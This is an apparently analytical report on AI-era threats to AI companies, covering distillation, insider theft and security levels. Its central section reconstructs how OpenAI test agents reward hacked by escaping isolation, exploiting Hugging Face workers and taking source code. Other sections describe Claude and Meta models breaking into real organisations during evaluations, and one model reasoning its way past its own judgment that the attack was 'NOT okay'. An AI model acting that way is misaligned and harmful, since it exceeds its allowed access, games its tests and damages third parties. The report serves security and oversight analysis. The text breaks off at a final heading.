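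Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition and a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, comes closest to a neutral judge. He read the report at the Washington Post's invitation and said that Cathedral had found significant problems. He said that every large company struggles with the risk from outside applications that connect to its systems, but that the test had exposed gaps in how Anthropic managed its suppliers and that Anthropic could have done better. His assessment seems about right, and his criticism is more specific than Cathedral's. An employee who resigned publicly in September had already made part of it, attacking Anthropic for, among other things, relying on conventional commercial software.

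Both companies had a stake in how people interpreted the test. Three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral for security work, and the administration was working with it on simulated conflicts involving AI. Anthropic was weeks from going public, and investors valued it at about $2 trillion, according to Matthews. An unnamed senior official told the Washington Post that the speed of the break-in was shocking, and that if a few young people at a new startup could do this, foreign rivals might not be far behind. That inference is reasonable, but the official belongs to an administration that employs Cathedral and had earlier barred Anthropic from Pentagon systems, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

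### Bug-bounty rules when agents do the testing

Anthropic's public complaint is too general to show whether Cathedral broke a rule, but it does point to the wider problem that bug-bounty rules are written for a person who reads them, works on one thing at a time and remembers it afterwards. The rules usually list which systems a tester may attack and require the tester to touch as little data as possible, stop once the flaw is proven, and report what happened.

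Anthropic can put its own systems on the list of those testers may attack, but it can't consent on behalf of the company that sells it human resources software. A flaw in that software may also expose the data of the supplier's other customers. A person who moves from one company's systems to another's will probably notice the new name on the login page and can stop to check. An AI agent may get in before its operator looks at the screen, unless the operator has built the limits into its tools. Telling the supplier afterwards, as Cathedral did, helps it fix the flaw but isn't the same as asking permission first.

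The rule about touching little data is hard to apply to AI agents. A person can prove access to a salary file by noting its name and closing it, but an agent finds out what a file is by reading it. Everything it reads goes to the AI model that runs it, often on another company's servers, which may keep a record. If an agent read a hundred salaries and no human saw them, Cathedral and Anthropic could disagree in good faith about whether that was minimal access. Rules for agents would need to specify which model may process the data, where it runs, and when the tester must delete the records.

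Reporting raises a similar problem, because a team of agents can take thousands of actions in a night and the people in charge will mostly know only what they read in the agents' summaries. Those summaries may be wrong, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign found, so a tester could file an incomplete report without meaning to hide anything. The simplest remedy is to require testers to hand over the machine record of every action, which the company can compare with its own logs. That would also have made the dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral much easier to resolve.

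Testers also have to decide when to stop. Hacktron's researchers told OpenAI about the problem roughly three hours after they took over the forum, and chose a harmless way to prove how far their access went. When several agents work in parallel, one may demonstrate the problem while the others keep moving into other systems. A company could ask for a named person who is on call throughout the test and can halt every agent at once.

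Agents also make testing easier, so companies should expect many more testers, with less experience. Since security staff can't tell a tester's agent from an intruder's, they have to block every agent before finding out whose it is, as Anthropic did. Registering agents before a test would reduce the confusion, but it would also warn the defenders, making the test less realistic.

### Evaluators and employees

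AI developers give outside evaluators early access to models, sometimes with the safeguards off, so that they can measure what the models can do. Anyone who broke into an evaluator might be able to use such a model without stealing its weights. In the best-documented 2026 incident involving an evaluator, the models being tested broke into other organisations. Anthropic found three such break-ins in its review of old tests, and The Deep View reported that they happened in exercises run with Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model each had the task of finding a piece of hidden text on another machine in a fictional network, and each broke into a real organisation instead. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed, according to Fortune (2026).

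AI did the hacking in those cases, and nobody stole anything from Anthropic. They are relevant to theft because another company was partly responsible for containing the models. If a model can escape through a gap in an evaluator's network, an intruder may be able to exploit a similar gap.

Employees can steal a company's secrets without using an exploit. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. The employee has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

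Neither accusation involves an AI doing the stealing, and AI is less useful to an insider, who can skip most of the stages that agents speed up. But when Hacktron took over an employee's account, it gained that employee's access to the code, and its activity would have looked like the employee's own to OpenAI's systems. Limiting what each employee can read or copy therefore protects a company equally against that employee and against anyone who steals their password.

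### Distillation

Someone who wants a model's abilities can also get some of them by asking it questions. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Most companies' terms of use forbid competitors from distilling their models.

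The copier usually chooses a skill, such as programming, and writes thousands of varied tasks that require it. The copier then trains the student model on the teacher model's answers until the student tends to produce similar ones, including on tasks it has not seen. Answers that show the reasoning are more useful than bare results because the student can learn the method as well. Companies therefore tend to show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, and copiers try to get the rest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one such campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models, apparently meant to reproduce their reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the full reasoning.

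A teacher model can also score another model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the score each one gets. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude to score attempts in this way. Anthropic published figures in February for DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers.

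| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, scoring of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about 1 percent of the total, and MiniMax for about 80 percent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

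The exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 per account. A busy programmer might send that many requests in a month or two, so most of the accounts would not have stood out by volume alone. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, says the developers reached Claude through proxy services. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Patterns across accounts revealed the campaigns, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and thousands of variations on the same narrow task. Anthropic attributes each campaign to its developer with high confidence and traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It described its methods but did not publish the records.

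The US government made a broader accusation on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They listed the models each company had used and said, for example, that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They also said the companies' systems automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

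Some of these details conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and R1 had been public since January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or may have merged several periods into one. Either way, the error is in the part of the advisory that looks most precise, which is a reason to treat the lists with some care.

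The agencies' largest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, but the published evidence doesn't establish this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation has contributed to China's AI progress. Developers first train a large model on trillions of tokens of general text, so billions of distilled tokens can't have replaced that stage. They could matter a great deal in the later stages, where a model learns to reason, write code and use tools from a much smaller amount of carefully chosen data. The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. That seems fair, but they did not offer a figure of their own.

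The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stressed that awareness does not mean the government directed the campaigns, and SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented government awareness as an inference, without direct evidence. China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). None of the six companies responded to The Next Web.

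The ministry is right about the technique, and the agencies agree. The agencies object to the fake accounts, hidden identities and broken terms of use. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out that American AI companies are themselves defending lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission. This weakens the companies' position when they describe learning from someone else's output as theft, though it doesn't make the fake accounts legitimate.

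Stopping distillation can hurt honest customers. The agencies advise AI companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to quietly give suspected distillers slightly worse answers. A distiller who knew about the change would move to another account. But a company that runs Claude over a million documents can look much like a distiller, and eSecurity Planet warned that high volume alone does not prove anything. The Next Web observed that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A security team that relies on a model to check its code could then miss flaws.

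Anthropic has since tried measures that depend less on guessing who the customer is. In October it stopped users from altering the earlier part of a conversation, which limits one way of extracting the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). By late November, the American government and AI companies were clamping down hard on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. If those developers now fall behind, that would support the claim that distillation was central to their work, though tighter limits on chips would explain it equally well.

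The two restrictions affect each other. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales, because Chinese developers can draw on abilities that American companies have already paid to develop. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale takes advanced chips, so the limits slow distillation too. Both can be true, because a developer that distils needs fewer chips than one that builds everything itself, but still needs many.

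### How a distilled copy differs from stolen weights

Stolen weights give the thief the whole model, including abilities that its maker has never offered to the public. A model trained by distillation learns only what its developer thought to ask about and the original model did not refuse to answer. Distillation also requires a reasonably good model to start from. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, has argued that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results, according to Axios.

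An AI company can also do more to counter distillation than weight theft. While distillation is under way, the company can close the accounts involved, change what its model reveals, and release a better model that the distiller would have to start copying. Once weights are stolen, it can do almost nothing, because the thief can run the copy indefinitely without contacting the company.

Safeguards are lost in both weight theft and distillation. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards or run it without the filters around it. Someone who distills the model trains a new one, which Anthropic says is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a developer who collects answers about programming has no particular reason to collect refusals too. That developer could add its own safeguards, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can remove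 them.

The safeguards on public models offer some protection against the distillation of cyberattack skills. Claude's public versions block most cyber work, so a distiller can't easily collect thousands of worked examples of intrusions from them. But the largest distillation campaigns targeted coding and tool use by agents. Those skills are most of what an agent needs to attack a network, and a company can't block them without losing its ordinary customers.

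### State-backed groups and frontier models

In February 2026 Google's analysts wrote that during 2025 they had not seen any of the state-backed hacking groups they track directly attack frontier models, the most capable AI models. This is important evidence against the more alarming accounts, because Google tracks many such groups, builds frontier models itself, and had seen state-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia use Gemini to help attack other targets.

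The statement covers only the groups that Google tracks and the attacks that it noticed, so a successful theft might have gone unnoticed. An employee who passes on secrets would not count as a hacking group attacking a model. The statement also describes 2025, before models could complete long intrusions on their own. The break-ins of 2026 show that outsiders can reach valuable parts of an AI company, but researchers ran the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and reported what they found. Hacktron reached code, Cathedral reached internal messages, and neither test led to a confirmed theft of weights.

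Google's analysts also suggested that spies might not bother to break into a company now that a developer can copy some of a model's abilities through the same interface that customers use. That explanation applies only to models that the public can use. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, which put it out of reach of ordinary distillation. Anyone else who wanted its abilities had to build an equal model, get hold of an approved user's access, or steal the weights.

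## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that were taking a hacking test set by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in order to do better on the test. They ran mostly on a model available only inside OpenAI. The intrusion is the best-documented case of AI agents breaking into an AI company. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI later published a technical report that dates many of the events to the minute.

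Each company saw a different part of the attack. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, while Hugging Face had its own server records and some logs it recovered from a computer the agents had used as a base. The two accounts mostly agree, but they are not fully independent because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, as Forlini noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

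### The test and the earlier warnings

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to build a working exploit for a given vulnerability. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards reduced and without its classifiers, the separate models that normally detect and block dangerous requests. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other.

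Two OpenAI models took part. An unnamed research model, trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, did most of what followed. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month.

Some of the tasks may be impossible. About 22 percent of them, 198 in all, have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An agent that rarely gives up and can work for a very long time on an impossible task will often look for some other way to get the score. AI researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join in the unauthorised activity the harder the task was and the longer they worked on it.

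The behaviour had started months before, in training. In May, agents that lacked a file they needed began leaving notes for each other in an internal service meant only to supply them with software. By 26 May, some of them had used the same service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both around that time, but the work continued.

Some of this rule-breaking earned good scores, so reinforcement learning trained the model to do more of it. OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run behind the research model and found that agents had probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

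On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. By then agents had held administrator rights over the service for most of a day. They kept those rights until 4 July, when their traffic crashed the service.

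OpenAI responded more strongly to that crash. It found the intrusion, took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

According to OpenAI's own timeline, the vulnerability that the agents used in July was new, but staff had already seen agents message each other, reach the internet and take over the software service. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the incident as resulting from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know how significant the messages between agents were. It also accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

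### From leaked passwords to administrative access

The agents got out through a zero-day in the same internal service. They then needed an outside computer to work from, and found one belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer had left a program open to anyone on the internet. The agents did not breach Modal's own platform. According to Forlini, they broke into a total of four accounts on four outside services.

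The main events ran as follows. The times are in UTC and come from OpenAI's report, except the last, which comes from Hugging Face.

| Time | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet from the test environment |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Ran code on the Modal customer's machine |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Got a Hugging Face machine to disclose internal secrets |
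| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Joined Hugging Face's private company network |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Copied private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action |

The 14 credentials belonged to ordinary users and were in a public dataset. They let the agents upload files under those users' names but gave the agents no special privileges on Hugging Face.

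When someone uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, company machines called workers automatically open it to prepare a preview. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset, and the worker that opened it returned some of its own secrets, including credentials that Hugging Face's services used to communicate with each other. About eleven hours later, the agents had a second technique that made a worker run their commands.

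The agents then followed the usual stages of an intrusion. They used one worker's privileges to take over the machine it ran on, then found a credential for the tool that managed access to the clusters where Hugging Face's workers run. A cluster is a group of machines under a common control system. OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in a single worker to having administrative access in several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, which served real users.

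They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. One of the credentials let them add the Modal customer's machine to Hugging Face's private network, as if it belonged to an employee. This got them past the network protections around the company's source code, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents' last recorded action came 46 hours after their first command. They took the code about 33 hours in, so Hugging Face would have had to shut them out about 13 hours sooner to prevent the theft. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

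MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the agent changing routes and rebuilding its access whenever defenders closed a path. The activity ended after the security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

### The 17,600 actions

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the attackers took from 9 to 13 July, an average of fewer than three a minute, which is slow for software. The agents were unusual because they read each result before deciding what to try next, and kept doing so for more than four days.

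Forlini reported that most of the actions failed. A person who failed that often would probably have moved on to an easier target. But a failed attempt set the agents back little, and another agent could start from wherever the last one had got stuck. Hugging Face concluded that agents let an attacker try many more routes and replace the failed ones faster.

The total is probably an undercount, because Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence mainly from logs on an outside machine that the agents used as a base, and OpenAI's report describes agents that reached Hugging Face by other routes. But the total also includes some work on that machine from before the agents got into Hugging Face. It is a better measure of how much evidence the defenders had to read than of how much effort the break-in took.

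Much of that evidence was encrypted. Hugging Face deciphered most of it with an AI model it ran on its own computers, because the commercial models it tried first refused much of the work.

### What the agents left alone

The agents had administrative access but took very little from customers. Hugging Face says they opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark called CyberGym. They also read some technical records of search queries. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), no other customer models, datasets or applications were affected.

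Hugging Face had already reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and had checked that the software it publishes was clean. The software check was important because a change there could have spread to many other companies. The agents did alter one private code repository and propose a change to it, but the change never went into a release.

The agents took private data from a few users, mostly about hacking tests. OpenAI reports that they downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account and copied other private data, some of it encrypted, to public places on Hugging Face. Some summaries understate this. For example, SANS, a security training organisation, cited Hugging Face as saying that no user data was taken.

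They could have taken much more. They held credentials for Hugging Face's production databases and dozens of outside services but had little use for them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that whenever the agent issued a destructive cloud command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This kind of caution probably spared Hugging Face some damage, but it did not make the clean-up much easier, because a company can't leave a machine running on the assumption that the intruder meant well. SANS says Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

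### How many agents took part, and why

Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, although Hugging Face's reconstruction often refers to "the agent". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through the improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay for the review, but it could remove non-public information from the text.

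The accounts differ slightly on what the agents wanted. Hugging Face believed they were looking for the test answers, and OpenAI also describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to more than a thousand transcripts, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many had already found a way to produce a correct-looking answer without solving the task, but they held back because they thought the scorer would check their method. They hoped Hugging Face's files would help them fool that check.

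The scorer did no such check. The agents broke into a company to get round an obstacle that did not exist.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the transcripts show that the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. This contradicts Forlini's suggestion in July that the models might not even have thought of what they did as cheating. The agents took part because they thought it would help the group, so they had no wish to harm Hugging Face, as its chief executive said at the time.

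### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July. The next day, while ExploitGym was still running, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any of its own data was affected.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's own research systems. The attacks began on 9 July, when one agent planted a doctored copy of a test program where other tests might fetch it. OpenAI found no evidence that any test did. On 13 July, agents again took administrative control of the internal software service.

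The most serious part came on 19 July. In one test, agents took control of the machine running their environment and moved through the connected network. In another, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the earlier agents would therefore not have been enough, because later ones could continue their work.

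That day the agents gained administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also set up connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal research systems to the internet. The company says none of this affected customer data or its products.

The monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later, which most companies would consider a good response time. During those hours, the agents read the secrets and took over the underlying machine. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent solved its assigned task the way OpenAI had intended.

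At first nobody connected the alarm with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Both companies were investigating the same incident, as OpenAI said publicly on 21 July. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model.

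OpenAI realised that its agents were behind the attack a week after it ended. OpenAI might have taken longer if other agents had not set off an alarm by attacking the company itself. In some ways, the delay is more worrying than the escape. Any isolated environment may have an undiscovered flaw, but OpenAI had complete records of what its agents were doing and thinking, and the agents discussed the attack openly in them.

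### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic began reviewing its old tests on 23 July and by the next day had found all three of Claude's break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April. As at OpenAI, the evidence had been available before anyone looked for it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that the models behaved quite differently from one another.

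The first case had the most serious effects. A fictional company in the exercise happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, found the real website and broke into it. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

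In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers download from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malicious code. Claude collected that company's credentials and used them to gain further access. Earlier in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.

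The third model, an unreleased research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the company had told Claude that it had no internet access. That description is fair for the third case but less so for the first, since a model that has recognized that it is inside a real company's database has enough information to stop. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but that three incidents are too few to show a trend.

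Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. During a hacking test, its model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and broke into a company that Meta has not named. The model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, according to Meta's statement in Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that a source told The Information the model also changed the company's internal systems. Meta has published far less than OpenAI or Anthropic did, so it isn't clear whether the model understood that its target was real.

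A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models attacking real people and companies on their own. Only OpenAI's agents had to break out of isolation. Anthropic and Meta both used environments from the same contractor, Irregular, and in both cases the internet connection was open by mistake, so the three incidents are not independent evidence of how often isolation fails.

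The cases also required very different levels of skill. Claude got in with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities, while the Hugging Face intrusion took a much larger and more inventive effort. An organisation with weak passwords is apparently at risk even from a model that reaches its systems by accident.

### What follows about criminals and states

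None of these attacks had a human attacker behind it, so they are indirect evidence about people who want to attack. But the Hugging Face intrusion is strong evidence of what agents can do without a person directing them. They found new vulnerabilities, combined them with leaked credentials and took administrative control of a real company's systems. Tests on AISI's networks had not established whether agents could do this against a company that was defending itself. Hugging Face was defending itself, but the agents took its source code before it could stop them.

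It is much less clear who else could do the same. The research model found the main way in and did most of the work. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy, played a smaller part. One of them repeated the technique for running commands on a worker after others had discovered it, but failed in its attempt to get wider access to the cluster. Nobody gave the two models equal chances, so this is not a fair comparison, but it suggests that in July the public model could repeat a known technique more easily than it could discover a new one.

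OpenAI's safeguards would also have made a difference, though perhaps a smaller one than its report implies. In experiments after the incident, its models were more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This measures how often a model attacks without being asked. A criminal would ask for the attack, so it matters more whether the model would agree or could be tricked into it. The classifiers address that risk more directly, and OpenAI says they would have flagged the high-risk parts of the test.

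The attack also used a lot of computing power, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them reason for much longer than its customers can. Nobody has published the cost of the attack. A typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network cost $429, and 700 agents at that price would cost about $300,000. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower. A state or a successful ransomware gang could afford that, but it would be a lot for a lone criminal to spend on one target. But the agents duplicated a good deal of each other's work and were trying to solve hundreds of unrelated tasks, so an attacker with a specific goal might need far fewer agents.

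Hugging Face was also a favorable target for the agents, because its service requires it to open files from strangers and 14 of its users' credentials were already public. OpenAI says the agents defeated "hardened production environments", which is accurate for some layers but overstates how hardened others were. Other companies have different weak points, and this case doesn't show how long the agents would have needed to find them.

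In other ways, the danger is greater than this incident suggests. The agents were looking for information about a test. With the same access, an extortionist could have copied the databases and locked the machines. A spy could have avoided detection, kept the access for months, and tried to alter models that thousands of other companies download. Nobody had told the agents to avoid notice, and they made thousands of failed attempts. A careful human operator could have made them slower and harder to spot.

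The best evidence about how criminals use AI still comes from attacks they carried out. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, a wiki entry based on findings by the firm Gambit Security, reports that one person used two AI systems to break into Mexican government bodies over about seven weeks, with nine targets in all. The attacker didn't need an unreleased model, but a person still had to run the operation. The ransomware attacker in Unit 42's investigation also set the goals personally, and had several agents pass stolen passwords to each other through shared files. This coordination between agents was a small version of what happened at Hugging Face, so criminals already have the basic idea.

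OpenAI calls deliberate attacks by groups of agents a "credible near-term threat" and predicts that they will be more sophisticated than the July intrusion. The threat does seem credible and near, because later models have solved AISI's hardest network, which shows how quickly ability has grown since July. The prediction of greater sophistication is a guess about how well attackers will organise their agents, and OpenAI's only evidence for it is the general pace of progress. Most of what the agents did after getting in was conventional. Elastic, which sells security software, matched the stages of the attack to detection rules that its customers could already switch on. Those rules would also help against a hostile group, if someone acts on the alarm in time.

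The inference is more direct for states. A government with its own frontier model, or a stolen one, would have strong models without safeguards and enough computing power to run hundreds of them at once, as OpenAI's agents did that July. It would also have people who could choose the target and tell the agents what to look for. Few governments have all of this today.

A targeted government would have trouble telling such an attack from an accident. Schneier thought there would have been an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company's model. For the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery, nobody could have ruled out that they had.

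## How AI companies defend against attacks at machine speed

The usual standard for an AI company's security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND. RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It then described five security levels, one for each class. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

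| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login; staff can open only what their jobs require |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Encrypted weights, stored only on servers; outside security reviews; bug bounties |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
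| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

The leading cyber powers can run level 4 operations more than 100 times a year. They reserve level 5 operations for the few targets they want most, which could well include the weights of a leading model.

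The hardware limit at level 4 relies on the weights being large. Copying one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days if the hardware allows only ten megabits per second. That slows an intruder to the pace of a human attacker, whom most companies have time to catch. Some of RAND's experts thought this control very useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. It does little to protect source code or a list of unfixed vulnerabilities, which are small enough to copy in minutes.

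RAND's levels apply only to weights. A later RAND study found that the ideas behind better training methods are hard to secure because they are compact and easy to pass on, which is also part of why they are valuable.

The scale also reflects what attackers could do in 2024. RAND told companies at level 3 to plan for zero-days, but it associated large stocks of them with states, which is one reason level 4 requires four layers. AI models have since found thousands of zero-days. A criminal gang with such a model would still lack a state's spies and ability to tamper with hardware, but controls that were enough against gangs in 2024 may no longer be enough.

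### Where the companies stand

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, pointed out that AI companies do not say publicly which level they have reached. The speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, puts leading developers at roughly level 3 and credits Anthropic with parts of level 4. For example, Anthropic allows only approved programs to run, and it limits how fast data can leave, though it enforces this limit in the network rather than in hardware.

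The 2026 tests only partly fit this estimate. Neither Hacktron nor Cathedral is known to have reached any weights, as expected at level 3. In July, however, OpenAI's own agents started inside its research network, as a dishonest employee would, and took administrative control of a cluster. Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, so on that evidence OpenAI's research systems were below level 3 that month.

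The companies' plans for the higher levels have differed. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an older, critical post, only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and Google DeepMind planned only as far as level 4. The post expressed doubt that either plan was on schedule. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off training the next generation of models partly because they required a higher standard of security than it then had (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

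### What the higher levels would cost

Reliable cost figures are hard to find. In 2024 RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 at any price, because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Companies would have to redesign data centres, develop specialised hardware and probably get help from national security agencies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of an older talk, estimated that the research and development would take about five years.

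Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to do this work, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. IFP, the think tank that published the proposal, wants the country to have the tools ready even if companies do not install them all at once. That makes sense for data centres and other things that take years to build, unlike access rules, which a company can tighten in a week.

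Securing model weights can slow research. A researcher who can now experiment directly on the weights might have to get a colleague's approval, work through software that permits only certain operations, and leave all devices outside the room. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could be secure only if a company cut access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible. RAND proposes building better software for working with the weights, so that more people can use them without being able to copy them.

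A company that accepts these burdens alone may fall behind. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* argues that even a safety-focused developer should not adopt level 5 on its own, partly because less careful competitors would put it under pressure. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests a less burdensome first step, in which companies give level 4 protection to internal models that are riskier than anything they sell. The events of July support this idea, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. But researchers do much of their most valuable work on such models, so even this narrower rule would slow the work that companies least want to delay.

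### Controls that slow an intruder

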